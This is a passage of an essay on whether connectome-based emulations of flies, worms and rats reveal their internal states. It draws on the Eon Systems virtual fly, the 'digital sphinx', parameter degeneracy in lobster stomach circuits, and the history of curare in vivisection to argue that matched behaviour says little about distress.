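In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled the parts of the fly's visual system that detect motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types. They fixed the wiring and trained the model on a task to set its 734 free parameters: a time constant and a resting voltage for each cell type, and the strength of one synapse for each kind of connection.

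The network was trained to estimate the pattern of movement in video clips. A small second network read the estimate from the simulated neurons, but it received only one instant of activity at a time. Motion can't be detected from a single instant, so the simulated fly neurons had to detect it.

The training used no recordings of neural activity, so recordings were a fair test. The team trained 50 versions and compared the best ten with results from 26 earlier studies. Some visual neurons respond to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer. Experimenters knew the preference of 32 of the cell types, and the typical response across the models was right for all of them. The models also detected motion in the right cell types, T4 and T5. Models with the same wiring but random parameter values mostly had the right preferences for brightening or dimming but not the right preferred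 directions of motion, so the training added something that the connectome lacked.

However, the 50 versions did not all work in the same way. In living flies, a cell type called T4c responds to upward motion. It did so in one group of versions, but in a second group it responded to downward motion, and in a third it had no preferred direction. The groups' average errors on the training task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the second group's error was less than 0.4 per cent higher than the first's. In the second group, two of the cell types that feed T4c had also swapped their preferences for bright and dark. Lower error did go with more realistic direction tuning across the whole set (a correlation of 0.60), but the task score of a single version from the second group would have given little reason to suspect a fault.

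One more measurement resolves this. Discarding the versions in which T4c has the wrong preference leaves versions that are also right about its two input types. This works only if someone has recorded the right cell in a living fly.

Lappalainen and colleagues also explored when this kind of modelling should succeed. They built artificial networks, then trained copies on the same task, specifying only which neurons were connected. The median correlation between activity in the copy and in the original was 0.85 when each neuron connected to 10 per cent of its possible partners, and 0.38 when it connected to 80 per cent. Real brains are sparsely wired, which is encouraging, though the fly's visual system also has an unusually regular structure that kept the number of free parameters low.

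### The worm's movements and its signals

The best-known recent worm model to link brain, body and environment is BAAIWorm, which Mengdi Zhao, Lei Ma and colleagues published in *Nature Computational Science* in December 2024. The National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* announced it as the journal's cover story. BAAIWorm's neurons have realistic shapes and many compartments, and the modellers used recorded activity as well as the connectome. The simulated worm senses an attractive substance, its neurons drive its body, and it zigzags towards the source much as a real worm does. An earlier project, described in *OpenWorm*, also connected simulated neurons to a simulated worm body moving through fluid or gel.

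The network contains 136 neurons, chosen because published studies had linked them to sensing or locomotion, according to a passage from the paper that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted. That choice is sensible for studying movement, but it means the model produced realistic zigzagging with fewer than half of the worm's neurons, so the match gives no information about the other 166.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested whether signals travel through a worm as its wiring suggests. They bred worms in which a focused beam of light could activate a single neuron. They held each worm still, activated one neuron in its head every 30 seconds, and recorded how the others responded. Across 113 worms they obtained results for 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, activating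 the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second.

They then ran the same experiment in a model based on the connectome. Pairs predicted to respond strongly did tend to respond more than others, but the predicted sizes fitted the measurements worse than a single average value would have. (The statistic $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect fit, was below zero.) When the researchers fitted the strength and sign of each connection to the measurements, agreement improved but remained poor. Agreement was also somewhat better in mutant worms that cannot release certain chemicals outside their synapses. In normal worms these chemicals can carry signals between neurons with no direct connection, sometimes in under a second.

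This does not prove that BAAIWorm's internal activity is wrong, because Randi and colleagues tested a different and simpler model, and a worm that is held still may not process signals as a crawling one does. But it does show that the connectome does not guarantee correct internal activity in a model. The atlas can be used to check that activity. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* reports stimulating simulated neurons one at a time to produce a map that can be compared with the atlas. Such a comparison can reveal a fault even when the simulated worm moves perfectly.

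### Eon Systems' virtual fly

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae, walked on and ate. A display of simulated neurons flickered beside it. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly, and the posts drew millions of views.

A few days later, Eon Systems explained how the fly worked in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The engineers had combined existing parts. The central brain was the one-parameter model described above, whose lead author, Philip Shiu, had since joined Eon. The body was NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly with 87 joints based on an X-ray scan of a real fly.

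The two ran in a 15-millisecond loop. The program turned events in the virtual world into sensory neuron activity, so dust on the antennae activated touch neurons and contact with food activated taste neurons. It then calculated the brain's response, converted a few of the results into commands, and simulated the body for the next 15 milliseconds, which changed what the fly sensed. Eon's engineers acknowledge that a 15-millisecond step may be too slow for some behaviours.

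Very little information passed from brain to body. A fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, but the program used only a handful. Two, called DNa01 and DNa02, controlled turning, another controlled forward speed, and others triggered grooming. MN9, a motor neuron, triggered feeding. The engineers decided how strongly each neuron should influence the body, and they describe such choices as "somewhat arbitrarily chosen by hand".

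These signals went to controllers that had already learned to walk by imitating real flies, not directly to the legs. Eon's engineers compare the descending neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, which let one predict where the car will go without simulating the engine. The analogy is reasonable for predicting the fly's path. But the graceful walking, which impressed viewers most, came from the controllers, and any source of a "forward" signal would have produced it.

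The visual display, which came from the motion-detection model by Lappalainen and colleagues, was even less connected to the behaviour. The engineers fed that model's activity into the main brain model, but they call it somewhat "decorative" because it had little effect on what the fly did.

In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the Carboncopies Foundation argues that a body that can already balance and walk smooths out bad signals, hiding a brain model's mistakes. With a body this constrained, it argues, a random generator or another species' brain could produce behaviour that looks like a fly's. The virtual world made fly-like behaviour even easier to produce, since there was probably only one sensible thing to do at each moment, whether cleaning off the dust, following the trail or eating the food. The foundation wants testers to compare the simulated neurons with recordings from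 flies, including flies not performing any task.

Srinivas Turaga, one of the scientists behind the visual model, made a similar point in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. He suggested that any random network attached to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly. Shiu told the magazine it was fair to say the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly", and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. The Transmitter reported that Eon had trained the connection between brain and body with deep reinforcement learning. Eon Systems says that people set it by hand and that only the controllers were trained, but Turaga's objection applies in either case.

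Eon Systems acknowledges that the model largely lacks hunger, arousal, learning and hormonal change, and warns against reading the result as proof that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's behaviour. The company was less careful in its earlier announcement. According to the passage quoted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, it said the brain model had predicted motor behaviour with 95 per cent accuracy. That figure matches the model's score on the proboscis screen, where answering "no" every time would have scored 87 per cent. The model's accuracy across all the predictions was 91 per cent.

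The engineers had not yet given the simulated fly's body an escape behaviour, an omission especially relevant to distress. When they activated neurons that detect a looming object, such as an approaching predator, neurons involved in escape became active in the brain model. If those escape neurons had fired during the demonstration, the simulated fly would have shown no sign of it.

### The digital sphinx

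Bingni Brunton, a neuroscientist at the University of Washington, started building the deliberately absurd worm-brained fly of *The digital sphinx* a few months before Eon's video appeared, and hurried to finish it afterwards. Eon had once approached her and her colleague John Tuthill about working together, but nothing came of it.

The worm's 302 neurons formed the brain, with connection strengths based on signed synapse counts, as in BAAIWorm. The fly's body had 148 sensors measuring the angles of its legs and trunk and how fast those angles changed. Brunton and colleagues connected these sensors at random to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, so a neuron the worm uses for smell might receive the angle of a knee. They trained neither these connections nor the worm's brain.

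Training changed only the decoder, an artificial neural network that compressed the activity of the worm's motor neurons to 16 numbers and turned these into forces for 42 actuators in the fly's six legs. The decoder learned to reproduce the joint movements of real walking flies through deep reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher score. The simulated fly then walked with realistic joint angles and coordination between its legs.

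A fly's legs alone use more motor neurons than the worm has neurons of any kind. Brunton and colleagues conclude that the worm's brain served only as a source of varied activity, which the decoder learned to translate into steps, and that a network with random connections would have done as well. The Eon fly had a real fly connectome, so a sympathetic viewer could still suppose that some of its behaviour reflected a fly's brain. The sphinx walks just as well with a worm's connectome, so its walking cannot be explained that way.

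The journal *eLife* published the paper in August 2026 together with its reviews. The reviewers accepted the warning but thought the experiment left important gaps. *The digital sphinx* has no control condition, so the claim that a random network would do equally well remains a guess. The first reviewer asked for three controls: a version with shuffled worm connections, one with a random network and one with a simple dynamical system in place of the brain.

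The second and third reviewers worried that walking was too easy a test. Worms move by wiggling rhythmically and flies walk with a rhythmic gait, so the decoder might have used a real rhythm in the worm's circuits. If so, the model would be a bad emulation of a fly but not entirely meaningless. The third reviewer also suspected that a worm's connectome would do much worse at a task such as navigating by sight. This matters for distress because some signs of it, such as struggling or tremor, are rhythmic, while others, such as giving up food to avoid a shock, are not.

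The third reviewer also asked whether the researchers could have used the results to tell if the model was meaningful, had they not known it was absurd. They might not have known, for example, if they had used a fly's brain and connected the senses properly.

### What scrambled wiring reveals

Another group has run some of the missing controls on a fly model. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the fly connectome as the core of a network called FlyGM. A trained encoder feeds in sensory signals from the body, activity spreads along the fly's real connections, and a trained decoder drives 59 actuators. Each neuron also has its own trainable values. The team trained FlyGM to imitate an ordinary artificial network that could already control walking, then improved FlyGM with reinforcement learning.

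Several alternatives went through the same training. One was the connectome with its connections shuffled, though each neuron kept the same number of inputs and outputs. Another was an entirely random network of the same size, and a third was an ordinary artificial network with no connectome. The table gives the average error in the simulated fly's orientation, in degrees.

| Network | Slow walk in a straight line | Faster walk with a sharp turn |
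|---|---|---|
| Real wiring, with synapse counts and signs | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| Real wiring, all connections equal | 4.9 | 11.0 |
| Shuffled wiring, all connections equal | 7.8 | 13.6 |
| Random network, all connections equal | 12.1 | 125.4 |
| Ordinary artificial network | 6.8 | 13.9 |

The fly's real wiring reduces the error by about three degrees in the fairest comparison, between the second and third rows, where neither network has synapse counts or signs. Some of that advantage comes from the trainable values in each neuron. When the team kept all connections equal and either removed these values or made groups of neurons share them, the real wiring did no better on the sharp turn than the shuffled wiring with trainable values in each neuron.

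On a slow, straight walk, even the random network kept the fly within about 12 degrees of its target. A person watching a video could easily take any of the five for a walking fly. Telling them apart requires measuring the error, making the task harder and having a scrambled network for comparison.

FlyGM and the random network also differed in their internal activity. In FlyGM, the sensory, central and motor neurons developed distinct patterns of activity that changed as the fly sped up, paused or turned. In the random network, activity looked much alike across all the groups. Jin and colleagues consider the patterns in FlyGM consistent with earlier recordings from flies, though they did not compare the two neuron by neuron.

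Even the model that walks best in the table may have a large internal fault. Jin and colleagues treat glutamate as excitatory, while Shiu and colleagues treat it as inhibitory because experiments in flies suggest that it usually is. The two models therefore assign opposite signs to nearly a quarter of the fly's neurons, yet both did well on their own tests. The decoder and the trainable values can compensate for a wrong sign when the task is walking. There is no reason to expect them to restore the effect of bitter taste, which disappeared from Shiu and colleagues' model when its glutamate neurons were made excitatory.

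### Flies at play

The Eon fly and FlyGM both had to leave out the nerve cord, which turns signals from the brain into leg movements, because their connectome covers only the brain. The September 2026 map of the male fly includes the nerve cord, which Mineault calls a potential game changer for simulations because modellers can now trace a path from the brain to the neurons that drive the legs.

Public demonstrations came first, and hundreds appeared online within weeks, according to *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome* (Webb, 2026). One put a fly on the user's computer desktop, and another connected the brain to *Super Mario 64*. A widely shared video appeared to show a fly playing *Beat Saber*, a virtual-reality game in which players slash at blocks in time to music. Its maker said that the fly was overtrained on one song and its performance did not carry over to others, so it was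 hardly using what it saw. Other projects trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, as in the sphinx, or adjusted the connectome itself until it could do the task.

Some people found the trend disturbing, and one Reddit user feared that people were torturing the virtual fly. Mineault replied that nobody had uploaded a fly, that virtual fly brains are not conscious and that no fly was being tormented. His technical points support the first claim well and remove one reason for worry. If a trained network is playing the game, nothing the fly does on screen, however frantic, is evidence that a fly's brain is in distress.

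They give less support to his claim about consciousness. Showing that the behaviour comes from elsewhere removes the evidence for distress, but it is not evidence that distress is absent. The stronger reasons to think these flies feel nothing are that the models leave out so much and that real flies may not feel anything either. Webb also thinks the connectome is unlikely to be sentient. He is uneasy about disrespect, and about what people will do if they carry the same habits over to a connectome from a cat or a human baby.

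### How much a match is worth

A behavioural match is stronger evidence for a model when wrong models rarely produce it. In the sugar shuffling test, the real connection strengths produced the response every time and shuffled strengths produced it once in 100 attempts, so the response favours the real strengths over shuffled ones by 100 to 1. But a worm's brain, a shuffled fly's brain and a network with no connectome have all produced a walking fly when paired with a trained decoder. Seeing the fly walk is therefore almost no evidence that the brain model is right, and careful measurement of how well it walks is only modest evidence.

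Beating random networks is also weak evidence that a model works like the animal. The versions of the visual model with upside-down motion detectors had the right wiring and almost the right task score, and they would easily have beaten a random network. To find out whether a model works like the animal, a tester has to compare it with versions that contain plausible mistakes, such as a wrong sign for glutamate or a missing chemical signal, and find a test that each of those versions would fail.

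This partly answers the reviewer's question about the sphinx. Its makers could have detected a problem without knowing that the brain came from a worm. They could have replaced the brain with a random network and checked whether performance fell. They could also have activated single neurons, as Randi and colleagues did in worms, and compared the responses with those in a living fly. Passing both tests would not have proved the model right, since the first shows only that the wiring matters and the second covers only recorded neurons. Failing either would have been informative, and neither test depends on how good the walking looks.

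A match also supports only the parts of the model that produced the behaviour. Agreement about sugar is good evidence about the feeding circuit but very weak evidence about any circuit for fear or pain, if a fly has one. Similarly, if Eon's engineers added an escape behaviour to their fly, a convincing leap away from a shadow would show only that a signal had reached the escape controller. To learn whether the signal arose as it does in a fly, they would have to silence the same neurons between the eye and the escape neurons in the model and in living flies, and see whether the escape failed in the same cases.

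## Different internal states behind the same behaviour

Some versions of the fly visual model had a motion detector tuned to the wrong direction, yet they scored almost as well as the correct ones. This is an example of parameter degeneracy, in which many different sets of parameters produce the same observable behaviour. It matters for distress because a modeller who has matched an animal's behaviour may have found any of those sets, and they may not all put the emulation in the same internal state.

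### A two-step circuit

In the simplest example, an input $x$, such as the pressure of a pinch, produces some internal activity $h$. That activity then produces a visible response $y$, such as the force of a flinch:

$h = a \cdot x$, and $y = b \cdot h$.

The parameters $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of the two connections. Suppose $x$ is 2 (all the numbers here are invented). In one circuit, $a$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 4, so $h$ is 1 and $y$ is 4. In a second circuit, $a$ is 4 and $b$ is 0.5, so $h$ is 8 and $y$ is still 4. An observer who sees only the pinch $x$ and the flinch $y$ can work out that the product $ab$ is 2, but not the value of $a$ or $b$. If distress means a value of $h$ above 5, the second circuit is in distress and the first is not, although both produce the same flinch.

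Pinching harder does not distinguish the circuits, because both obey $y = 2x$ at every pressure. The flinch also hardly changes the probability of distress. Suppose $a$ and $b$ could each lie between 0.1 and 10, with the same probability for every doubling. The probability that $h$ is above 5 is then about 30 per cent before the test and about 35 per cent after the observer sees a flinch of 4.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed the general case, where $x$, $h$ and $y$ are lists of numbers and $a$ and $b$ are matrices of connection strengths. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $a$ with $Qa$ and $b$ with $bQ^{-1}$ leaves the output unchanged but changes the internal activity from $h$ to $Qh$. (Setting $Q = 8$ turns the first circuit above into the second.) This leaves so much freedom that they could choose connections whose internal activity,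 plotted as points, formed an elephant. They then trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, and reshaped its internal activity into a picture of two elephants without changing its answer to any training image.

They also looked for pressures that would make the internal activity less arbitrary. Tolerance of noise in the connections did this, but good performance on new examples and tolerance of noisy inputs did not. With noise scaled as Braun and colleagues scale it, the expected error in the two-step circuit grows with $h^2 + b^2$. That sum is 17 for the first circuit and about 64 for the second. Its minimum is 8, when $h$ and $b$ are both 2 or both −2. Real synapses are noisy, so living brains may have settled near such solutions. A model fitted on a computer is under no such pressure unless the modeller adds it, and even then $h$ could be positive or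 negative.

### Twenty million stomach circuits

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied degeneracy in an unusually well-understood circuit in the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. The circuit produces the pyloric rhythm, in which a pacemaker group fires a burst, followed by a neuron called LP and then a group called PY. This sequence repeats every second or two.

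The team reduced the circuit to three model neurons and seven synapses. Each synapse could have one of five or six strengths, from zero to strong enough to largely determine the receiving neuron's voltage. Each neuron came in five or six versions with different densities of ion channels. The team simulated all 20,250,000 possible circuits.

They called a circuit "pyloric-like" if its three neurons burst in the right order, with a pause after the pacemaker, and 20 per cent of the circuits passed. They based a stricter standard on recordings from 99 lobsters. A circuit counted as fully pyloric if it fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average on each of 15 measurements of the rhythm, including the length of a cycle, the duration of each burst and the delays between bursts. 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent, met this standard.

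The circuits that passed had little else in common. They included all 150 possible combinations of model neurons, and six of the seven synapses took every strength that the team had tried, including zero. The exception was the synapse from LP to PY, which was stronger than 3 nanosiemens (on a scale that ran to 100) in only 0.1 per cent of them. The team then tightened the standard again. They picked a fast, a medium and a slow rhythm and, for each one, collected the circuits that came within 10 per cent of it on all 15 measurements. The three groups contained 534, 633 and 207 circuits, and in each group most synapses still varied over the whole range. The pacemaker was more constrained, since fast and slow rhythms needed different versions of it.

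Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of simulations can show that real nervous systems vary this much. Their doubt is reasonable for lobsters, but it does not help a modeller. Even if the parameters of real lobsters vary little, someone who searches for parameters that reproduce the rhythm could still end up with any of the 452,516 sets that do.

### Alike at rest, different under stress

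Circuits that respond identically in ordinary conditions may respond differently in unusual ones. Suppose that $h$ in the two-step circuit cannot rise above 10, just as a neuron cannot fire faster than some maximum rate. When $x$ is 2, both circuits still respond with 4. When $x$ is 4, the first circuit responds with 8, but the two-step circuit responds with 5 because $h$ stops at 10.

Heat has a similar effect on crabs, whose body temperature follows that of the water and can range from 8 to 24 °C in a day. Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013), in *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, used a drug to isolate the pyloric pacemakers of 14 crabs, then warmed them from 11 to 31 °C. The differences in speed between animals did not grow significantly up to 19 °C, but grew a lot above that. Three pacemakers kept speeding up, four levelled off or slowed down, and seven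 stopped, some gradually and others abruptly. Simple mathematical models that behaved very similarly at 11 °C also diverged in this way when warmed, and their exact parameters at 11 °C determined how they failed. *In vivo effects of temperature on the heart and pyloric rhythms* reports that when 12 living crabs were warmed, their heartbeats became irregular at different temperatures.

In *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit*, Alonso and Marder (2020) built 36 models of the pyloric circuit that all produced the same rhythm at 10 °C and kept it up to 25 °C. The electrical currents behind the rhythm changed with temperature, and did so differently in each model. Between 10 and 25 °C, the sodium current in one model's pacemaker more than doubled, while in another it fell slightly. A current that ended each burst at the lower temperature might no longer do so at the higher one,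 so blocking it could have different effects at the two temperatures. In extreme heat, the models failed in different ways.

Injury can also expose a hidden difference. In *Hidden synaptic differences in a neural circuit underlie differential behavioral susceptibility*, Sakurai, Tamvacakis and Katz (2014) found that one inhibitory synapse in the swimming circuit of the sea slug *Tritonia* varies in strength between animals, but that these differences do not affect normal swimming. When the researchers cut a particular nerve connection, however, the synapse's strength helped to determine how badly each animal's swimming was impaired. Artificially strengthening or weakening the synapse changed the impairment but did not affect normal swimming. According to the review *The Consistency of Gastropod Identified Neurons Distinguishes Intra-Individual Plasticity From Inter-Individual Variability*,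 the cut stops about half of the animals from swimming.

The divergence is sometimes predictable. Onasch and Gjorgjieva (2020), in *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability*, modelled a large family of rhythmic circuits and identified groups of ion channels that, when disturbed, had similar effects in otherwise quite different circuits. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic* reports that, in models of the pyloric circuit, random changes to the neurons' own ion channels disrupted the rhythm more than changes of the same size to the synapses. This is a problem for emulation, because a connectome gives at least a count of the synapses but very little information about ion channels.

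Pain and fear usually arise in unusual conditions, such as injury, illness or the approach of a predator. A modeller who checks that an emulated rat explores, eats and sleeps like a real one has therefore tested it in the conditions where degenerate circuits are most likely to behave alike. Degeneracy also complicates attempts to relieve distress. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* points out that neurons which behave alike in isolation can respond very differently to the same change in their parameters. A dose of simulated morphine that calmed one emulation might do little for another that had passed the same tests.

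### What a connectome settles

All the circuits in the lobster database had the same basic wiring diagram, except where a synapse had a strength of zero. A complete connectome with synapse counts is a much tighter constraint. But according to the theoretical work summarised in *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, it is still compatible with many patterns of activity, which recording from a few of the neurons can narrow down.

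Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied when a connectome and the activity of some neurons are enough to predict the activity of the rest. In each test, one simulated network, the teacher, stood in for a biological brain. A second network, the student, had the teacher's connectome but not the properties of its individual neurons, such as how strongly each one responds to input. They adjusted the student until it matched the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then compared the rest. Two of the teachers used real fly connectomes, one from the larva's movement circuits and the other from the adult's system for tracking which way it is facing.

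With the connectome and recordings from a small number of neurons, the student could predict the activity of the unrecorded neurons well above chance. Without the connectome it could not do so, even though it matched the recorded neurons. The number of recordings needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity, which is roughly the number of independent patterns required to describe it, and not on the size of the network. If thousands of neurons rise and fall together in three patterns, a few well-chosen recordings may be enough. The theory can also be used to identify which neurons would be most useful to record next.

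This result is encouraging for emulation, with some reservations. The student had the correct wiring from the start, whereas a modeller copying a real brain must also estimate the strength of each synapse and allow for chemical signals that travel outside synapses. The recordings also have to include the relevant patterns. If an experimenter records only calm animals, the data may lack a pattern that appears when an animal is in pain, and the result gives no reason to think that the model will reproduce it correctly.

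Matching behaviour without such recordings can even favour the wrong internal activity. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) models the mushroom body, the part of a fly's brain that learns which smells predict reward or punishment. The model had to learn 60 smells, and Liu varied seven properties that the connectome does not specify. When Liu chose settings at which the real wiring learned well, it scored 0.09 higher on memory than a version with some of its connections shuffled. But when Liu searched only settings consistent with measurements from flies, the shuffled wiring scored higher by the same margin.

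One unmeasured quantity accounted for the reversal, the share of neurons responding to a smell that belong to a type called α′β′. The real-wiring model learned best when this share was low, but imaging of living flies implies that it is about 44 per cent. Around that value the model learned adequately in only 1 of 120 settings. So the settings that made the model behave like a fly don't match a fly's brain. Liu concludes that something is wrong with the model, perhaps a missing mechanism, rather than that flies have badly designed brains.

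Another of Liu's results did not depend on the model's settings. Flies have separate dopamine neurons for reward and punishment, and keeping them separate helped the model in 88 per cent of the settings where it learned well and never made it worse. A conclusion about an emulation can therefore be reliable even when many of its parameters are uncertain.

### From parameters to feelings

A model's feelings are not necessarily underdetermined just because its parameters are. The feelings would also have to depend on something that differs between the parameter sets that fit. Parameters produce behaviour through the activity of the neurons, and two models could have very different parameters but nearly the same activity.

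In the lobster study, for example, success was measured by the activity of the neurons themselves, and the model had only three, so the circuits could not differ in the activity of unmeasured neurons. The 452,516 circuits had similar patterns of firing despite different ion channels and synapses. Nobody thinks a stomach circuit feels anything, but if the neurons that produce pain could also fire similarly with different parameters, and pain depended on their pattern of firing, the differences in parameters might not matter. In the backwards motion detector, by contrast, the activity itself was wrong.

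Variation between living animals is another reason not to worry too much. Prinz and colleagues cite measurements in which the same current in the same identified neuron varied severalfold between animals. Human brains must also differ in many of their synapses and ion channels, yet it is reasonable to think that one person's toothache is much like another's. If small differences in parameters could remove pain or turn it into pleasure, we would expect people to differ far more than they seem to.

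But this argument covers only the variation found in living animals, whose nervous systems developed under continuous regulation and whose ancestors survived heat, hunger and injury. A modeller's parameters have only had to meet the modeller's own criteria. Prinz and colleagues suggest that fewer of their model circuits would pass if the circuits also had to work under a range of neuromodulators. If Nowotny and Rabinovich are right to doubt that real circuits vary so much, the argument is even less reassuring, because many parameter sets that fit the behaviour would have no living counterpart.

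A functionalist, who thinks that a mental state is defined by what it does, could also object to the two-step circuit. In the first circuit $h$ is 1 and the next connection multiplies it by 4. In the second $h$ is 8 and the next connection multiplies it by 0.5. The internal states have the same cause and the same effect, so perhaps they differ only in their units, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. In that case, it is unclear why the larger number would mean more pain.

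The objection is right if $h$ only produces the flinch. But suppose $h$ also affects memory, through a connection of strength 1 in both circuits. The pinch then leaves a memory of strength 1 in the first circuit and 8 in the second, so the two states have different effects. A modeller who had checked the flinch but not the memory would have missed this difference. If the modeller had also matched the memory and every other effect of $h$ in every situation, only the choice of units would remain open, and a functionalist would see no difference in feeling. Such a match is close to the complete match of dispositions that Chalmers's argument requires.

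Behaviour therefore constrains distress more tightly when the modeller has matched more of the effects of distress. Pain interrupts whatever an animal is doing, disturbs its sleep, raises its heart rate, teaches it to avoid places, and makes it give up food for relief. A model that matches only the flinch could be wrong about all of these. A model that matches only walking has hardly been tested on pain, and the digital sphinx shows that even the walking may not depend on the brain.

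Some evidence suggests that demanding tests narrow the range of internal activity. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 networks on four tasks, including keeping track of a position while moving. As the tasks became harder, the networks' internal activity became more alike, although their connection strengths became more different. Someone who expects degenerate brains to feel alike would hope for this result. But none of the tasks involved pain or fear, and making a model better at navigation would not necessarily make its pain more realistic.

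### Observations that narrow the gap

The table shows which observations can tell the two circuits apart.

| Observation | $a = 0.5$, $b = 4$ | $a = 4$, $b = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Flinch when $x$ is 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Flinch when $x$ is 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Flinch when $x$ is 4 and $h$ cannot exceed 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Flinch when $x$ is 2 and an experimenter adds 1 to $h$ | 8 | 4.5 |
| Value of $h$ when $x$ is 2 | 1 | 8 |

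An experimenter can tell the circuits apart by pushing them to their limits, as heat did with the crabs, or by stimulating the internal activity directly. Adding 1 to $h$ increases the flinch by $b$, and once the experimenter knows $b$, they can calculate $h$ from the ordinary flinch.

The last three observations are useful only if someone has also made them in the original, ideally while it was in the state the emulation is supposed to share. Fitting a model to recordings made without stimulating any neurons is less reliable. In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues found that standard networks fitted to cortical recordings predicted the effects of new light stimulation poorly, and that adding some biological constraints improved the predictions.

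Modellers don't need to measure everything. Liu worked out, for 52 combinations of a claim and an unmeasured property, whether narrowing that property to a fifth of its range could reverse the claim. It could in only two combinations, both involving the share of α′β′ cells. Modellers could do the same for distress by keeping every parameter set that passes their tests, rather than only the best-fitting one, and counting how many put the affective circuits into a state like that of an animal in pain. If nearly all or nearly none do, the remaining freedom in the parameters hardly affects the answer. If a third do, as in the two-step circuit after one flinch, the modellers should look for the measurement whose predicted value differs most between those sets and the rest, and make it in a living animal.

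## Distress that is present but not shown

Suppose that nearly all the parameter sets that pass a modeller's tests put an emulated rat's affective circuits into a state like that of a rat in pain, yet the emulation sits quietly in its simulated cage. If it is in distress, it is a false negative, meaning a distressed emulation that shows no markers of distress. The tail-pinch example treated blocked output as a single hypothesis, but the output could be blocked in any of several places.

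### The output channel, link by link

A squeal is produced and detected in five stages. The affective circuits make a pinch unpleasant. Expression circuits, such as the periaqueductal grey, turn that state into the pattern for a squeal. Descending neurons carry the pattern towards the motor neurons, and the body model converts it into breath, muscle tension and sound. Finally, an observer's measure registers the sound, perhaps through a virtual microphone. Any of the four links between these stages can break while the affective state continues.

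The link from the affective circuits to the expression circuits may be too weak. In the two-step circuit, if a modeller set $b$ close to zero, the flinch would almost vanish however large $h$ became. A missing neuromodulator could have a similar effect by leaving the expression circuits just below their firing threshold. Even a link that works properly can produce behaviour that doesn't look like distress. A frightened rat often freezes, and an observer may mistake its stillness for calm.

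The link from the expression circuits to the descending neurons can break if the connectome is incomplete, or if the program passes on signals from only a few chosen neurons, as Eon's did.

Next, the body may have no way to perform the behaviour. An emulated rat with a rigid block for a head cannot tighten its face. Rats also make alarm calls at about 22 kilohertz, and a body model that updates a thousand times a second cannot vibrate that fast. A controller that has learned only from healthy animals may turn every command into a healthy gait, so that the emulation never limps. (Training can also silence an output that used to work.)

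Even with a perfect body, an emulation can show some signs of distress only if its surroundings allow them. A hermit crab can abandon its shell only if it has one, and a lame chicken can choose the feed with the painkiller only if somebody offers it. An emulated rat alone in an empty box has nothing to give up, nowhere to hide and no drug to seek.

An observer can miss distress that the body expresses, even in a living rat. A frightened rat may call at 22 kilohertz, which most adults can't hear. In an emulation, a log that records the position of the face once a second could miss a wince.

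Small doubts about each link add up. As an invented example, suppose that each of the four links works with probability 0.9, independently of the others, so the whole channel works with probability 0.66. If the emulation was beforehand as likely as not to be in distress, and squeals exactly when it is distressed and the channel works, there is a 26 per cent probability that a silent emulation is in distress.

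### Curare and the still animal

Physiologists met this problem in the nineteenth century, when they used curare, a paralysing poison, to hold animals still during experiments. Many assumed that it also stopped pain. According to *Making the anaesthetised animal into a boundary object*, a history of the 1875 Royal Commission on vivisection, the French physiologist Claude Bernard had already given them reason to doubt this. He kept the poison away from a frog's limb, and the limb still reacted to a prick. He also cited survivors of curare poisoning who said they had been conscious while paralysed. Bernard nevertheless cut open conscious animals under curare, according to *Animal Experiments in Biomedical Research*.

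The physiologists who gave evidence in 1875 disagreed about whether curare was an anaesthetic. George Henry Lewes thought it probably was an absolute one, partly because he did not believe in conscious sensation without motion. Anyone who accepts that principle will count every paralysed animal as free of pain, whatever is happening in its brain. The commissioners recommended against treating curare as an anaesthetic until the question was better settled, and Parliament wrote this into section 4 of the *Cruelty to Animals Act 1876*.

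Doubt about whether curare abolished sensation as well as movement lasted for decades. *What We Owe to Experiments on Animals* (1904) quotes a Professor Rüffer, who held that the larger doses used in laboratories abolished both. The short article *Curare* (1916) pointed out that only people who had recovered from the poison could settle the matter, but many inquiries for the article brought just two replies. More direct evidence came in 1947, when a volunteer was completely paralysed while awake and afterwards described breathlessness and choking.

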